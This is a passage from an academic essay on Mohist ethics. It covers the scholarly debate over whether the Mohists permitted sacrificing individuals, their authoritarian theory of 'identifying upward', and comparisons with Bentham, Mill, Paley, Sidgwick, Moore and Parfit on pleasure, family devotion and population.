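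*Human Value in the Later Mohist Texts* restates the case. In Book 26, Heaven praises the sage-kings for loving those it loves, and Kim takes this to imply that there are others it does not love. In Book 27, the Mohists say that Heaven sends disease and misfortune to people who defy it.

The obvious objection is that the Mohists cite the sun, which shines on good and bad people alike, as proof of Heaven's love. Kim answers that they mention the punishments shortly before this passage. Shortly after it, they treat Heaven's punishment of murderers as evidence that Heaven loves the innocent.

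Heaven may still care about a person it punishes, just as a father may punish a son he loves. Kim replies that Heaven and the ghosts destroy the tyrants completely, and that the Mohists never suggest that Heaven still cares about them. This fairly describes the tyrants, but it is less clear that the Mohists would say the same of every wrongdoer. Kim himself notes that in Book 19 they call even an aggressor's soldiers Heaven's people. The frost that follows an emperor's bad judgements is a further difficulty, because it harms farmers however they have behaved.

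Kim thinks benefit is what makes an act right and that the Mohists exclude robbers because of the harm they do, so he is not a divine command theorist. But his proposal would change some decisions. Suppose a magistrate has caught a robber who is now too lame to rob again. He can execute or banish him, and both punishments cost the same and frighten other robbers equally. If the robber's life still counts, banishment is better. If his crimes have excluded him from the world that the magistrate must benefit, sparing him does no good that counts, unless his life is useful to someone else.

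## Whether one person may be sacrificed for the whole

A magistrate who no longer counts a robber's life can give the robber's crimes as the reason, but he has no such reason for discounting an innocent person's life. The Mohists aimed mostly at goods that belong to a whole society, and such a theory might allow a ruler to use or give up any member for the sake of the rest. This worry arises first over their account of government, which leaves people little room to live by their own standards.

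### Identifying upward

In Books 11 to 13 the Mohists explain why people need rulers. In their story of the time before government, people quarreled so bitterly over what was righteous that they injured one another with water, fire and poison. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fraser contrasts this with Thomas Hobbes's view that people without a state would fight because they pursue their own interests. In the Mohist story they fight because each is trying to do what is right.

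According to Book 11 (the Chinese Text Project's *Identification with the Superior I*), the disorder ended when the worthiest person in the world became Son of Heaven, or emperor. He could not govern alone, so he appointed three dukes and divided the world into states under feudal lords. The lords appointed officials, down to the heads of districts and villages. In Mei's translation, Heaven chooses the emperor, but Mei added "Heaven", and the Chinese does not say who chose him. In Book 13 (the Chinese Text Project's *Identification with the Superior III*), Mei writes that Heaven wished to unify people's standards, but in the Chinese it is "the world" that wished this. Fraser points out that the Mohists describe no contract and do not explain how people who disagreed so bitterly could agree on who was worthiest.

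The emperor then ordered everyone to report good and bad conduct to their superiors. "What the superior thinks to be right all shall think to be right", he said, and likewise for what is wrong. Village heads told their people to give up their bad words and deeds and copy the head of the district. The districts followed the lord, the lords followed the emperor, and the emperor had to follow Heaven, which sent storms if people followed him but not Heaven. The Mohists call this "identifying upward". The sage-kings devised punishments for those who refused, and Mozi compares these punishments to the main rope that controls a net.

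In Book 13 of the *Mozi*, the head of a clan announces that anyone who reports a person who benefits the clan will be rewarded as a benefactor, and that anyone who sees someone harm the clan and keeps quiet is as guilty as the offender. Lords give the same order for their states, and the emperor gives it for the world. In Book 12 (*Identification with the Superior II* in the Chinese Text Project), this system lets the emperor punish a man thousands of *li* away before everyone in the man's household knows what he has done. His subjects tremble and say that he sees and hears like a spirit, but he is only relying on what other people see and hear.

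Fraser finds the scheme "disturbingly totalitarian". Villagers can live together in peace if they agree that theft is wrong, even if they disagree about whether playing the flute is a waste of time, but the Mohists seem to want agreement on both. Fraser thinks a limited set of shared rules would secure order, and that a system with extensive individual liberty might serve inclusive care better. He also finds almost no interest in individuals elsewhere in Mohist politics. For example, the Mohists wanted to open government posts to able commoners because the state would work better, not because anyone deserves an equal chance.

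The Mohists have some defences. The emperor's order also requires people to admonish superiors who are at fault, so Fraser concludes that subjects must be able to judge for themselves. This protects subjects, but only narrowly, because the emperor also forbids them to "align together below". A farmer may tell the village head that a levy is unjust, but twenty farmers who first agree among themselves to resist it are probably doing what the emperor forbade.

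Rulers also have to serve a purpose they did not choose. In Book 12 the Mohists say that the ancient rulers received their posts to enrich the poor, enlarge small populations and bring order out of disorder, not to live in comfort. In Book 13 people are to report whoever cares for and benefits the world, which gives them a test that does not depend on their superior's opinion. Fraser (2010), in *Thematic Relationships in MZ 8-10 and 11-13*, argues that the three books were written in their present order. If so, the Mohists added this test last, perhaps because they noticed that a duty to agree with superiors is dangerous when the superiors are bad.

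The Mohists also thought that a corrupt ruler would undermine his own rule. If he gives posts to his relatives and flatterers, his people will band together and hide things from him. Reward and punishment will then stop working, because he and his people no longer judge by the same standards. This gives even a selfish ruler a reason to govern well, but it does not protect a minority. If ninety families in a village would be glad to see the other ten driven out, a ruler who drives them out keeps the support he depends on.

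Fraser's book makes the demand for agreement sound milder. He argues that the ruler's standards rest on values most people already hold, such as order and the good of the community, so people would not have to change much. Harris doubts this, because people who poison one another over their ideas of righteousness are unlikely to give them up easily. Harris is right about the story as the Mohists tell it, since it would be hard to see why people's standards had diverged so far if everyone had valued order so highly from the start.

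### Caring about a person and caring about a horse

The later Mohists asked how the individual is related to the whole. In Canon A2 they define a unit (*ti*) as part of a whole (*jian*, the same word as in *jian ai*, inclusive care). In Canon A7 they define benevolence as caring about units. The attached Explanation gives the example of caring about oneself, which a person does not do in order to make use of himself, and which is "not like loving a horse". A carter who feeds his horse only because it pulls his cart would have no reason to go on feeding it if it went lame.

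As Kim reports in *Human Value in the Later Mohist Texts*, Fraser takes this to mean that a benevolent person cares about each individual for their own sake, not just about humanity as a whole. Qianfan Zhang goes further and compares the Canon with Kant's principle that people must always be treated as ends and never merely as means. In *Human Dignity in Classical Chinese Philosophy*, Zhang also finds ideas of dignity in Confucianism and Daoism.

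The Explanation mentions only care for oneself, so this reading needs a further step, which Zhang takes from the doctrine of inclusive care, that people should care about others as they care about themselves. The step is reasonable, since a remark about self-love alone would be an odd way to explain benevolence. The earlier Mohists also distinguished caring about people from using them. In Book 9 they warn rulers that worthy officials who are not properly rewarded will complain that the ruler does not truly care about them and is only using them.

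One could object that benevolence is an ideal for sages. Fraser thinks the Mohists regarded it as admirable but did not require it of everyone. Kim replies that nearly everyone would then be free to care about other people as they care about horses, the attitude that the essays on inclusive care condemn. He concludes that ordinary people must at least aim at benevolence.

Kim therefore agrees that the people a benevolent person cares about are ends, but he disputes whether everyone is among them. He compares a benevolent person with the manager of a team, who picks and dismisses members according to how much they help the team, but values the current members for their own sake. In his view, benefit to the world settles whom we should care about, and Canon A7 applies only after that, to how we should care about them.

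### A finger, a hand and a life

Most of the evidence for Kim's view comes from the *Greater Choosing*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a collection of fragments, probably left over from longer essays. Johnston (2000), in *Choosing the Greater and Choosing the Lesser*, calls it a most difficult chapter with many textual problems. Some scholars have rearranged it heavily. Graham proposed that the sage weighs benefit and harm by preferring the total to the unit. That would answer the question about sacrifice directly, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Mohist Canons* objects that Graham relied on his own speculative reconstruction of a badly corrupt passage.

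In the fragment about the traveller who gives up a finger to robbers, the writer argues that a man who cuts off a finger to save his hand chooses the greater benefit and the smaller harm. The writer adds that if losing a finger and losing a hand would benefit the world equally, neither is preferable, and that the same is true of living and dying.

The word for a part of the body here is *ti*, which means an individual in Canon A7. This suggests a comparison in which each person is to the world as a finger is to a hand. But when a surgeon removes a finger to save the hand, the same patient bears the loss and gets the benefit. If one person dies to save everyone else, that person bears the loss and only others benefit. The writer does not discuss this difference.

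Kim infers that a person's life or death matters only if it makes a difference to the world's benefit. This sounds harsher than it needs to. A person is part of the world, and the Mohists count the world's population as a good, so a death normally does make a difference. The writer may mean only that neither of two outcomes is preferable if they are equally good after everyone's life, including this person's, has been counted.

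Translators disagree about the fragment's next passage, on killing. In Johnston's version of 2000, killing one man might preserve the world, but "it is wrong to kill one man to benefit the empire". It is right to kill oneself to benefit the empire. This would be a firm limit on the pursuit of benefit, of the kind that Wu and Ebrahimi Afrouzi think the Mohists recognised. The limit depends on reading *fei* as "wrong". The word can also mean "is not", and Fraser translates it that way. In his version, killing one person to preserve the world *is not* killing one person to benefit the world, whereas killing oneself to preserve the world *is* killing oneself to benefit the world.

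Fraser's version contains no prohibition, but it is puzzling because each of the two deaths preserves the world, and preserving the world surely benefits it. According to Kim, Chaehyun Chong explains the difference by intention, since only the person who gives up his own life intends to benefit people. Chong relies on a conversation in Book 46 (Chinese Text Project), in which an opponent, Wu Mazi, tells Mozi that Mozi's care for everyone has done no good and that his own lack of care has done no harm. Mozi asks him to imagine a fire that one man is bringing water to put out and another is bringing fuel to feed, though neither has reached it yet. Wu Mazi admits that he approves of the first man's intention and not the second's.

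Kim objects that the Mohists approved of executions and defensive war, in which people intentionally kill others and still benefit the world. He thinks instead that the Mohists found it awkward to *describe* killing someone else as benefiting the world, because benefiting the world is by nature something one does for other people. Killing oneself can be described this way without awkwardness. On this account, the writer is saying how to describe killing someone else, and the killing may still be permissible.

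The description is awkward, but Kim's conclusion that the killing is permissible rests mainly on the Mohist principle that righteousness is benefit, not on this awkwardness. A defender of Johnston's version would reply that the fragment may be an exception to that principle. Whichever translation is right, the writer distinguishes killing another person from killing oneself, although one life is lost in each case. A modern reader might explain this by consent, since someone who gives up his own life has agreed to lose it. The writer does not mention consent, but it would explain the distinction better than an awkward description does.

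### Robbers and people

The *Lesser Choosing* (Book 45) defends the execution of robbers, which the Mohists certainly approved of. Critics had evidently asked how people who claimed to care for everyone could kill them. The Mohists reply that although a robber is a person, caring about robbers is not caring about people, and "killing thieves is not killing men" (Chinese Text Project translation).

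The Mohists lead up to this with uncontroversial examples. A cart is made of wood, but riding in a cart is not riding wood. Huo's parents are people, but when Huo (a stock name for an ordinary person) serves them, he is not "serving people". Hating that there are many robbers is not hating that there are many people, and wishing there were no robbers is not wishing there were no people. The Mohists argue that since their critics accept these examples, they ought to accept the claim about killing too.

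The examples about hating and wishing are good, because a person can have an attitude to something under one description and not under another. A mother may dislike the noise in the next room without disliking her son's drum practice, if she doesn't know they are the same thing. But killing is not an attitude. The Mohists say in the same book that riding a white horse *is* riding a horse, and killing a robber seems just as plainly to be killing a person.

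Fraser reads "killing people" in the Mohist claim that killing robbers is not killing people as murder, so that executing a robber is not murder. Most people who accept capital punishment would agree, but the argument then takes for granted that the execution is justified. Kim thinks the claim is about who counts as "people", not about kinds of killing, because the neighbouring examples about there being no robbers mention no action. On his reading, "people" in the Mohist phrase "care about people" does not include robbers.

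A fragment of the *Greater Choosing* supports Kim. It says that a person can know there are robbers in the world and still care about the whole world, and that someone who knows one of two men is a robber, but not which, should not hate both. Kim infers that the Mohists start by caring about everyone and withdraw their care only from a person they know to be a robber, a kind of presumption of innocence. Chong offers a simpler explanation, that "care about people" just means people in general. Kim answers by citing the *Lesser Choosing*, which says that someone who has ridden one horse has ridden horses, but someone who cares about only some people does not count as caring about people.

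This rule is a problem for Kim as well as Chong. If caring about people has to include everybody, anyone left out must not count as "people" in the relevant sense. The Mohists make that argument about robbers, but they say plainly that Huo and Zang, names they use as stock examples, are people and that caring about them is caring about people. Withdrawing care from Huo would therefore mean no longer caring about people at all.

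### A statement or a question

Kim nevertheless argues that the later Mohists would sometimes withdraw care even from Huo and Zang. He cites a passage about Yu, the sage-king who controlled the floods. As Kim reads it, we care greatly about Yu for the sake of the world because Yu cares for others, and we hate a robber for what he does to the world, but simply as individuals neither adds anything to it. Kim concludes that what people do for the world decides whether we care about them at all. But the passage explains why Yu deserves *great* care. It does not show that an ordinary farmer, who has neither greatly helped nor harmed the world, must earn the basic care that everybody receives.

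The most directly disputed passage is section 44.18 in Johnston's numbering. The writer says that caring about Huo comes from thinking of Huo's benefit and not Zang's, yet caring about Zang as a person is the same as caring about Huo as a person. The writer then supposes that removing this care would benefit the world. In Johnston's later translation, which Kim follows, the line ends with a rhetorical question, "can one not do away with it?", implying that one must. Fraser translates the same words as a statement, "one cannot do away with it". Johnston's version requires giving up care for innocent people when that would benefit the world, which Fraser's version always forbids.

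The Chinese has no question mark or question particle, and it ends with *ye*, which often closes a statement. Kim points out that writers could omit the particle and that *ye* has several uses in this passage, so the grammar does not settle the matter. He relies instead on the *Mozi* as a whole. The Mohists treat benefit to the world as supreme and define righteousness by it, so he thinks it unlikely that one writer would place care for an individual above it without explanation.

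The lines that follow in the Chinese Text Project's edition support the opposite reading. The writer says that a son who serves his parents in a year of good harvest and one who does so in a bad year are equally devoted, and that outside circumstances cannot increase their devotion. He then says that if Zang's death would harm the world, he would look after Zang ten thousand times as well but would not care about Zang any more than before. If Zang's usefulness to the world cannot increase this care, it would be strange for the world's benefit to remove it. These lines make Fraser's statement the more natural reading, though in a collection of fragments neighbouring sentences may not belong together.

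Even on Fraser's reading, the line forbids only the removal of care and leaves open whether someone may kill a person he still cares about. Another fragment, from near the end of the book, seems to allow this: "Although all are loved equally, one may be chosen and killed". The writer compares this to a rat in a hole. Kim takes the fragment to permit the killing of an innocent scapegoat. But the writer does not say that the person is innocent, and a rat is an odd comparison for someone who has done nothing wrong. The fragment also does not fit Kim's claim that the killer has to stop caring, since the person killed is among those loved equally.

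Daniel Stephens raised a related objection in conversation with Kim. A utilitarian who sacrifices one person for many can say he cares about that person as much as anyone else and the sacrifice is still better on balance. Kim answers, citing the *Analects*, that early Chinese thinkers saw a contradiction in loving someone and aiming at his death. He therefore thinks the Mohists had to say that care stops before the killing begins.

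A captain who shuts a watertight door on his own son to save the ship still loves him. But the captain does not aim at his son's death, and would be overjoyed if the boy escaped through a hatch. Kim's answer is stronger for a scapegoat, because the plan fails if the scapegoat survives. Even so, someone could kill a scapegoat with horror and grief, and it would be wrong to say that he no longer cared about the victim.

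Kim also considers the objection that his comparison with a team does not fit morality, because a person's value is supposed to come first and the duty to protect him follows from it. He replies that the most important teams, such as surgical teams, tend to be the most exclusive, and asks why the community should not be at least a little exclusive too. But a surgeon dismissed by her hospital still belongs to the community, and its laws still protect her. Someone the Mohists removed from "the world" would belong to no wider group. Kim suspects that they would remove an innocent person only for a very large benefit.

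Suppose an invader promises to spare a city of ten thousand if its governor executes one innocent man. If Johnston's 2000 translation is right, the governor must refuse, though he may offer his own life instead. On Kim's reading, he may execute the man but must first stop caring about him. On Fraser's translation of the disputed line, he should go on caring about the man, but the line leaves open whether he may execute him.

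## How the theory compares with Western utilitarianism

Scholars have compared Mozi with the English utilitarians since the 1850s. Both judged conduct by its outcomes and took everyone into account, but they had different views of what makes an outcome good. They would therefore judge music, family duty and population size differently.

### How Mozi acquired the label

The British sinologist Joseph Edkins was the first to compare Mozi's views with utilitarianism. In January 1856 he wrote that they resembled Christianity in form but were really closer to the views of Bentham and of William Paley, an English clergyman who published a textbook of moral philosophy in 1785. Nie and Wu (2021), in *Utilitarianism and the Westernization of Modern Mohist Studies*, find that Edkins's article had no effect on Chinese scholars. In China the comparison began with Liang Qichao (1873–1929), a reformer who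 published a long study of Mozi in 1904.

When Liang wrote about Bentham in 1902, he translated "utilitarianism" as *leli zhuyi*, roughly "pleasure-benefit-ism", but for Mozi he switched to *shili zhuyi*, "practical-benefit-ism". He probably took the second term from a Japanese book by Takase Takejirō, who thought Mozi cared only about material things. Liang admitted that Mozi's devotion to hard living made him seem an extremely unlikely utilitarian. But he saw benefit as the guiding idea of all Mozi's doctrines, and thought Mozi's religion made up for what material benefit lacked.

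Hu Shi returned to the term *leli zhuyi* (utilitarianism) in his 1918 history of Chinese philosophy and applied it to the later Mohists. He relied on their definition of benefit as what one is pleased to get, and concluded that their thinking matched Bentham's and Mill's. Liang and Hu already disagreed about whether Mohist benefit is purely material or can include pleasure, and scholars still dispute this.

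The Chinese term that prevailed for utilitarianism, *gongli zhuyi*, was an unlikely choice, because *gongli* suggested official rank, personal wealth and quick profit. Chinese speakers still use *gongli* to criticise people who think only of their own gain. Yan Fu, who translated Thomas Huxley and Mill, asked in a comment of 1897 what was wrong with *gongli* if people pursued it in an enlightened way. Wu Yu, a fierce opponent of Confucianism, used Mozi to attack it. He complained that Mencius had mistaken King Hui's question about the good of his state for one about selfish gain. Wang Chong had made a similar complaint in the first century CE.

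Feng Youlan (1895–1990) applied the term *gongli zhuyi* (utilitarianism) to Mozi in his *Philosophy of Life* of 1926, and within about ten years several other historians of Chinese philosophy had followed him. In his doctoral dissertation, Feng wrote that Mozi spoke less of pleasure and pain than of "their objective counterparts, benefit and harm". This pairing does not fit the essay on music, where the Mohists grant that concerts please people but deny that they benefit them.

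Feng also found the Mohists "too utilitarian", because they sacrificed every immediate enjoyment to future wealth and population. That sacrifice makes them less like Bentham, since someone who adds up pleasures has no reason to leave out the present ones. In the 1960s, under the People's Republic, Feng dropped most of his arguments about Mohist utilitarianism and described the later Mohists as materialists.

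Hao Changchi dissents most strongly, arguing in *Is Mozi a utilitarian philosopher?* (2006) that Mozi's philosophy is "anything but utilitarianism". Hao takes utilitarians to be concerned with the interests of the individual self and the social majority, and Confucians with the family as a larger self. Mozi, Hao argues, is concerned with other people, whose material needs each of us has a duty to meet. Hao compares him with the twentieth-century French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought that ethics begins with a person's responsibility for others.

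Hao is right about the Mohists' stress on material needs but mistaken about utilitarianism. Utilitarians count minorities too, and they do not allow anyone to put his own interests first. Hao also does not mention that the Mohists want people to benefit *one another*, so each person receives benefits as well as giving them, and that Mozi often promises his listeners they will gain by it.

### What the two theories share

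Utilitarians count everyone's well-being equally. The Mohists never state such a rule in the core chapters, but they come close in Book 17, where every murder victim adds the same amount to the killer's crime. They also condemn lords who love only their own states. Interpreters agree, apart from Kim's proposal about robbers, that the Mohists don't count anyone's welfare for less because of rank or birthplace.

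The Mohists and the classical utilitarians differ on whose welfare counts. In *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick reports that Bentham and Mill included every being that can feel pleasure and pain. He agrees, because it seems arbitrary to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being. When the Mohists list the losses from war, they include oxen and horses that come back lean or never come back, but they count them alongside spears and chariots, as wealth the state has lost rather than as creatures that have suffered.

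The later Mohists extended their care to people not yet born. Sidgwick similarly argues that when someone lives cannot affect the value of his happiness, although the effects of our actions on later generations are harder to predict.

Neither theory deals much with fair shares. Sidgwick notes that the same amount of happiness can be divided in many ways and that the utilitarian formula does not determine which is best, so he adds a rule of equality to break ties. The Mohists object mainly to some people lacking necessities, which puts them closer to the modern view called sufficientarianism. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, describes this view as a form of consequentialism concerned with getting everyone above a threshold. Suppose a cartload of millet would either relieve a hungry family a little or delight a comfortable family a great deal at a wedding.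 A utilitarian who counted only pleasure would have to choose the wedding, while a Mohist would feed the hungry family.

### Pleasure, higher and lower

Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, begins by placing mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". He holds that the source of a pleasure makes no difference to its value. He remarked elsewhere that push-pin, a children's game, is as good as music and poetry if it gives as much pleasure. Paley, in *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy*, agrees that pleasures differ "in nothing but in continuance and intensity".

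John Stuart Mill, Bentham's best-known follower, thought that some pleasures are better in kind, not only in amount. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he proposed that one pleasure is higher than another if nearly everyone who knows both well prefers it and would not give it up for any amount of the other. He expected the pleasures of the mind, feelings and imagination to meet this standard, and said that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied.

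Suppose a village of two hundred people stops work for a day to hold a festival with beer and songs. They lose a few bushels of grain, which they can spare. Bentham would add up the pleasure of the day and subtract the loss. Mill would do the same but might give the songs more weight than the beer. The Mohists would count the lost grain and work as harms, and would count no benefit unless the festival made the villagers treat one another better.

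Mill's theory is further from the Mohists' than Bentham's is. Bentham thought music no better than other amusements and Mill thought it among the best things in life, while the Mohists thought it no benefit at all. Hu Shi's reading of the Canons would narrow the gap, but only for the later Mohists, and Kim has given good reasons to doubt that reading.

### Families and the sum of individual goods

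Bentham held that a community's interest is just the sum of its members' interests. On Fraser's reading, the Mohists instead began with the community, and counted kind fathers and devoted sons as part of what makes it good.

We can see the difference by imagining two villages where everyone is equally happy. In one, sons look after their old fathers. In the other, paid servants do it so kindly that neither the fathers nor the sons mind. Bentham would have to call the villages equally good. If Fraser is right, the Mohists would prefer the first, because the second lacks an important part of order. A list of evils in Book 15 supports him, since it includes fathers and sons who are not kind and devoted as well as lords who go to war.

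Not every utilitarian would side with Bentham. An objective-list theorist can hold that a son's devotion is good for his father whether or not the father feels any difference. This theorist could add up what is good for each individual and still prefer the first village. The contrast is therefore mainly between the Mohists and hedonists. Population is harder to divide into goods for individuals, because a large population is not a feature of anyone's life.

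The value of family devotion also raises a problem familiar to utilitarians. Suppose a man could reconcile two sons in another district with their fathers, but only by leaving his own father alone for a year. If devotion is simply something to promote, two devoted sons are better than one, and he should go. Hooker describes some recent consequentialists who avoid this result by giving extra weight to people close to the person acting. He rejects the related idea that doing something bad oneself is worse than two other people each doing something equally bad.

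The Mohists give no verdict on such a case. Under their later code, people should do more for their parents than for strangers, which suggests the man should stay. But they also admired Yu, who according to the *Mencius* spent eight years fighting the floods and passed his own door three times without going in. Fraser thinks the code is justified by its benefits to everybody. If so, the Mohists agree with Hooker in principle, and the man should stay only if a society in which sons stay at home is better overall.

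Utilitarians can also defend family devotion as a habit. Paley points out that people act more from habit than from reflection, and often have no time to think. In his example, calculation might not settle whether to give to a beggar who may be dishonest, but a wise man will give because he does not want to damage his own compassion. By the same reasoning, a son should not keep asking whether someone else needs him more than his father does. Paley values the habit for what it produces, whereas on Fraser's reading the Mohists also count the devotion itself among the goods they are trying to produce.

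### Bentham's aims for the law

The contrast looks smaller in Bentham's writing on legislation than in his theory of value. In *Principles of the Civil Code*, he says that the legislator should aim at the happiness of the whole political body and has four "subordinate objects": subsistence, abundance, equality and security. The more fully people enjoy these, the greater the sum of happiness. Bentham writes that social happiness "consists" in them, but since he measures happiness by pleasure and pain, he must mean that they produce it.

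Bentham's subsistence and abundance together largely correspond to Mohist wealth, and his security resembles order. He regards security as the principal object, because without it people have no abundance and cannot even be sure of food. His description of war closely resembles the one in Book 18 of the Mozi. He writes that war brings disaster at every moment and destroys in an instant what took an age to build.

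Bentham and the Mohists explain disorder differently. In Bentham's picture of life without law, people fight because they are hungry, and the fear of famine makes them so callous that they kill old people who can no longer hunt. In the Mohist account, people without rulers fight over what is righteous. Bentham therefore wants the law above all to protect what people have, whereas the Mohists want rulers to unify people's beliefs about what is righteous.

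Bentham's security also includes a person's confidence about the future. A farmer whose grain is stolen suffers from the loss itself and also from a separate "pain of disappointed expectation", because he had counted on keeping the grain. Bentham also places liberty under security, and part of liberty is protection against unjust members of the government. The Mohists give subjects little protection of that kind.

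Bentham leaves much more to individuals than the Mohists do. The sage-kings whom the Mohists admired even fixed the age of marriage and the thickness of coffins. Bentham argues that the law can do nothing directly about subsistence, because hunger already gives people every reason to work, and that it should not order them to seek abundance either. He thinks people acquire new desires as they satisfy old ones, and the effort to satisfy the new ones fills the granaries. Kim attributes the same observation about desire to the Mohists but thinks they drew the opposite lesson, that people should stop at what they need.

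Unlike Mozi's three goods, Bentham's four objects include equality and leave out population. Another difference appears when Bentham's objects conflict. He says that dividing property equally might require the legislator to take away what people already own, which would destroy security. Because he values all four objects for the sake of happiness, he can in principle decide between them by asking which choice would produce more of it.

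Van Norden opens his chapter on Mozi with Mozi's demand for a fixed standard and a passage in which Mill says that moral systems without utility have "no common umpire" when their rules conflict. The Mohists can appeal to benefit when custom and usefulness disagree, but they have no comparable standard for conflicts among wealth, population and order.

Bentham's theory is also simpler. Hooker argues that a theory assumes, rather than explains, each value it treats as basic. If happiness explains why food and peace matter, Bentham needs to assume only one basic value, while the Mohists need at least three. Hooker prefers the simpler theory only when it fits our moral convictions about as well as its rival. A Mohist could answer that Bentham's theory fits them less well, since it ranks the village of devoted sons no higher than the village of paid servants.

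Most of the Mohists' essays, though not the one on music, would also fit the view that wealth, population and order are only means to happiness, as Bentham's four objects are.

### Moore's longer list

Someone can judge acts by their results and still value things other than pleasure. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, a pupil of Sidgwick, argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that we should do whatever has the best results, but that pleasure is not the only good. He imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. He thought the greatest goods were affection between people and the enjoyment of beautiful things.

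Like the Mohists, Moore held that there are several basic goods that people should bring about. He also held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. This would suit the Mohist idea of order, since a village where fathers and sons care for each other may be better than one could tell by looking at each villager alone.

The two lists overlap only on affection, though. Moore puts beauty near the top of his, but the Mohists leave it out. Even on affection, Moore was thinking of close friends, while the Mohists were thinking mostly of fathers, brothers and rulers.

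### How many people there should be

Early utilitarians, like the Mohists, wanted a larger population, though this may seem to be where the two schools differ most. In his chapter on population, Paley argued that a decline in population is the greatest evil a country can suffer. He reasoned that people in the same country, at times not far apart, are about equally happy, so total happiness rises and falls with their number. His book was part of the Cambridge curriculum, and Le Mahieu (2002), in *Paley's Moral Philosophy*, credits it with shaping the political thinking of England's intellectual elite well into the nineteenth century.

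The Mohists would have agreed with William Paley that a state should aim to increase its population, but not with his advice about luxury. Paley thought that a population grows best where hard-working, frugal people make luxuries for a rich nation, because the work gives them a living. The Mohists thought that making luxuries such as carved jade took workers away from farming.

Paley's reasoning works only if average happiness stays the same as the population grows. Sidgwick noticed that utilitarians had largely overlooked what to do when it doesn't. If extra people lower the average but have lives worth living, he argued, we must weigh their happiness against the happiness everyone else loses. He concluded that population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible, not until the average is highest. Sidgwick admitted that this formula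 looks absurd when all the figures are guesses, but he thought rough reasoning needs an exact model to follow.

His formula still has opponents. A critic writing in Crooked Timber's *Utilitarianism* counts it among three errors that Sidgwick introduced into the theory.

Suppose two states have the same amount of land and are equally peaceful. In both, everyone has enough food, warm clothes and a sound house, but only the people of the state with the smaller population also have leisure, wine and music. The table scores each person's happiness on a scale where zero marks a life no better than no life at all.

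| Measure | Small state | Large state | Better state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average happiness | 9 | 3 | Small |
| Total happiness | 90,000 | 120,000 | Large |
| Wealth: people with enough food, clothing and shelter | All | All | Equal |
| Population | 10,000 | 40,000 | Large |
| Order | Peaceful | Peaceful | Equal |

Sidgwick and the Mohists both choose the large state here, but for different reasons. If the small state turned into the large one, its 10,000 people would each lose 6 points, or 60,000 in all. The 30,000 newcomers would gain 90,000, so Sidgwick would approve the change for its net gain of 30,000. The Mohists would count no loss, because their list of goods does not include wine, music or leisure beyond necessary rest.

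The two theories rank the states differently if average happiness in the large state falls from 3 to 2. Its total is then 80,000, and Sidgwick prefers the small state. By the Mohists' three goods, the large state is still better, provided that everyone is fed, clothed and at peace. This would hold even if the average were below zero, because people who are well fed and have dutiful sons can still be wretched.

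A Mohist could object that the table leaves out the granaries. Book 5 quotes an old saying that a state without three years' food in store is not really a state. If the large state ate everything it grew, one bad harvest would ruin it, and the small state would do better on wealth. The choice would then depend on how much stored grain an extra person is worth, which the Mohists do not say. Someone who thinks the Mohists valued population only for work and defence would also doubt that more people always count as a gain.

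By Sidgwick's formula, a state of a million people, each with a happiness of 0.2, has a total of 200,000, more than either state in the table. Results like this troubled later philosophers. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued more generally that for any population, however large and happy, some much larger population would be better by the total standard, even if its members' lives were barely worth living. He called this the "repugnant conclusion" because he found it very hard to accept, though he could not find a theory that avoided it without other serious problems.

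Judging a state by its average happiness avoids that result but leads to others that are just as strange. In the small state, a child with a happiness of 8 would lower the average, so it would be better not to have her, even though she would have an excellent life and harm nobody. If everyone in a state lived in terrible pain at −10, adding people in slightly less pain at −9 would raise the average and so count as an improvement.

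The Mohist goods rule out vast populations of starving people but not vast populations with drab lives, so whether they lead to the repugnant conclusion depends on why the million lives are barely worth living. If the people are hungry and cold, the state fails on wealth, and the Mohists could reject that outcome. Parfit later imagined lives with no pain and no pleasures except muzak and potatoes. A million people who had the potatoes, warm clothes and peaceful families would do as well as possible by the Mohist standard, even without the muzak, unless the state's granaries were empty.

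The Mohists never pose this question. They thought that land was plentiful and people were scarce, so they had no reason to imagine a state where every newcomer left the others worse off. Han Fei, a political thinker of the third century BCE who wrote about the Mohists as rivals, did raise part of the question. He observed that a man with five sons could have twenty-five grandsons before he died, and concluded that people multiply, goods run short and fighting follows. But he was explaining disorder, and did not ask whether having more people was good in itself.

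### The closest ancient predecessor

Tyler John (2023), in *Mozi*, a page of an online textbook on utilitarianism, calls the Mohists' theory "the closest ancient predecessor to utilitarianism". John bases this on reading the Mohists as wanting to maximise the benefit of all, with benefit meaning order, wealth and population. There is good evidence that they wanted to benefit everyone, but the evidence that they wanted to maximise benefit is mostly late, and the three goods are not what most utilitarians mean by well-being.

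Mohism resembles utilitarianism in a more important way than Epicureanism does, because modern utilitarians disagree about whether well-being is pleasure but all agree that everyone's well-being counts. The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BCE) taught that pleasure is the good, as Bentham did, but he advised each person to seek his own tranquil life and never asked anyone to add up the pleasures of the whole world. The Mohists did ask people to consider the whole world, though they did not include pleasure among the goods they wanted to promote.

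Scholars have also found utilitarianism in Confucian thought. Fang calls the Confucian view a "deliberated utilitarianism", and others have argued that Xunzi was a utilitarian, based on his theory that ritual serves society. Mao, in *The Rule-Utilitarianism Dimension of Xunzi's Ethics*, thinks that recent defenders of this reading of Xunzi have overlooked counterarguments, which come mainly from Western scholars. Even if the utilitarian readings are right, both need a good deal of reconstruction. The Mohists say outright that people should do what benefits the world and stop doing what does not, and no Confucian text of the period says this so plainly.

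Mozi was a predecessor of the English utilitarians but did not influence them. Mohism had disappeared as a school by about the end of the third century BCE, and Edkins made his comparison more than twenty years after Bentham died.

The Western utilitarian most like the Mohists is Paley. He wanted a large population, and he defined virtue as "doing good to mankind, in obedience to the will of God", for the sake of everlasting happiness. Like the Mohists, he argued that a benevolent deity wants people to be happy, so we can discover its will by asking what benefits them. He also used similar evidence, writing that if God had wanted misery, everything we taste could have been bitter. He considered toothache incidental, because the purpose of teeth is to eat. The Mohists had no such explanation for frost that kills crops, and treated it as a punishment.

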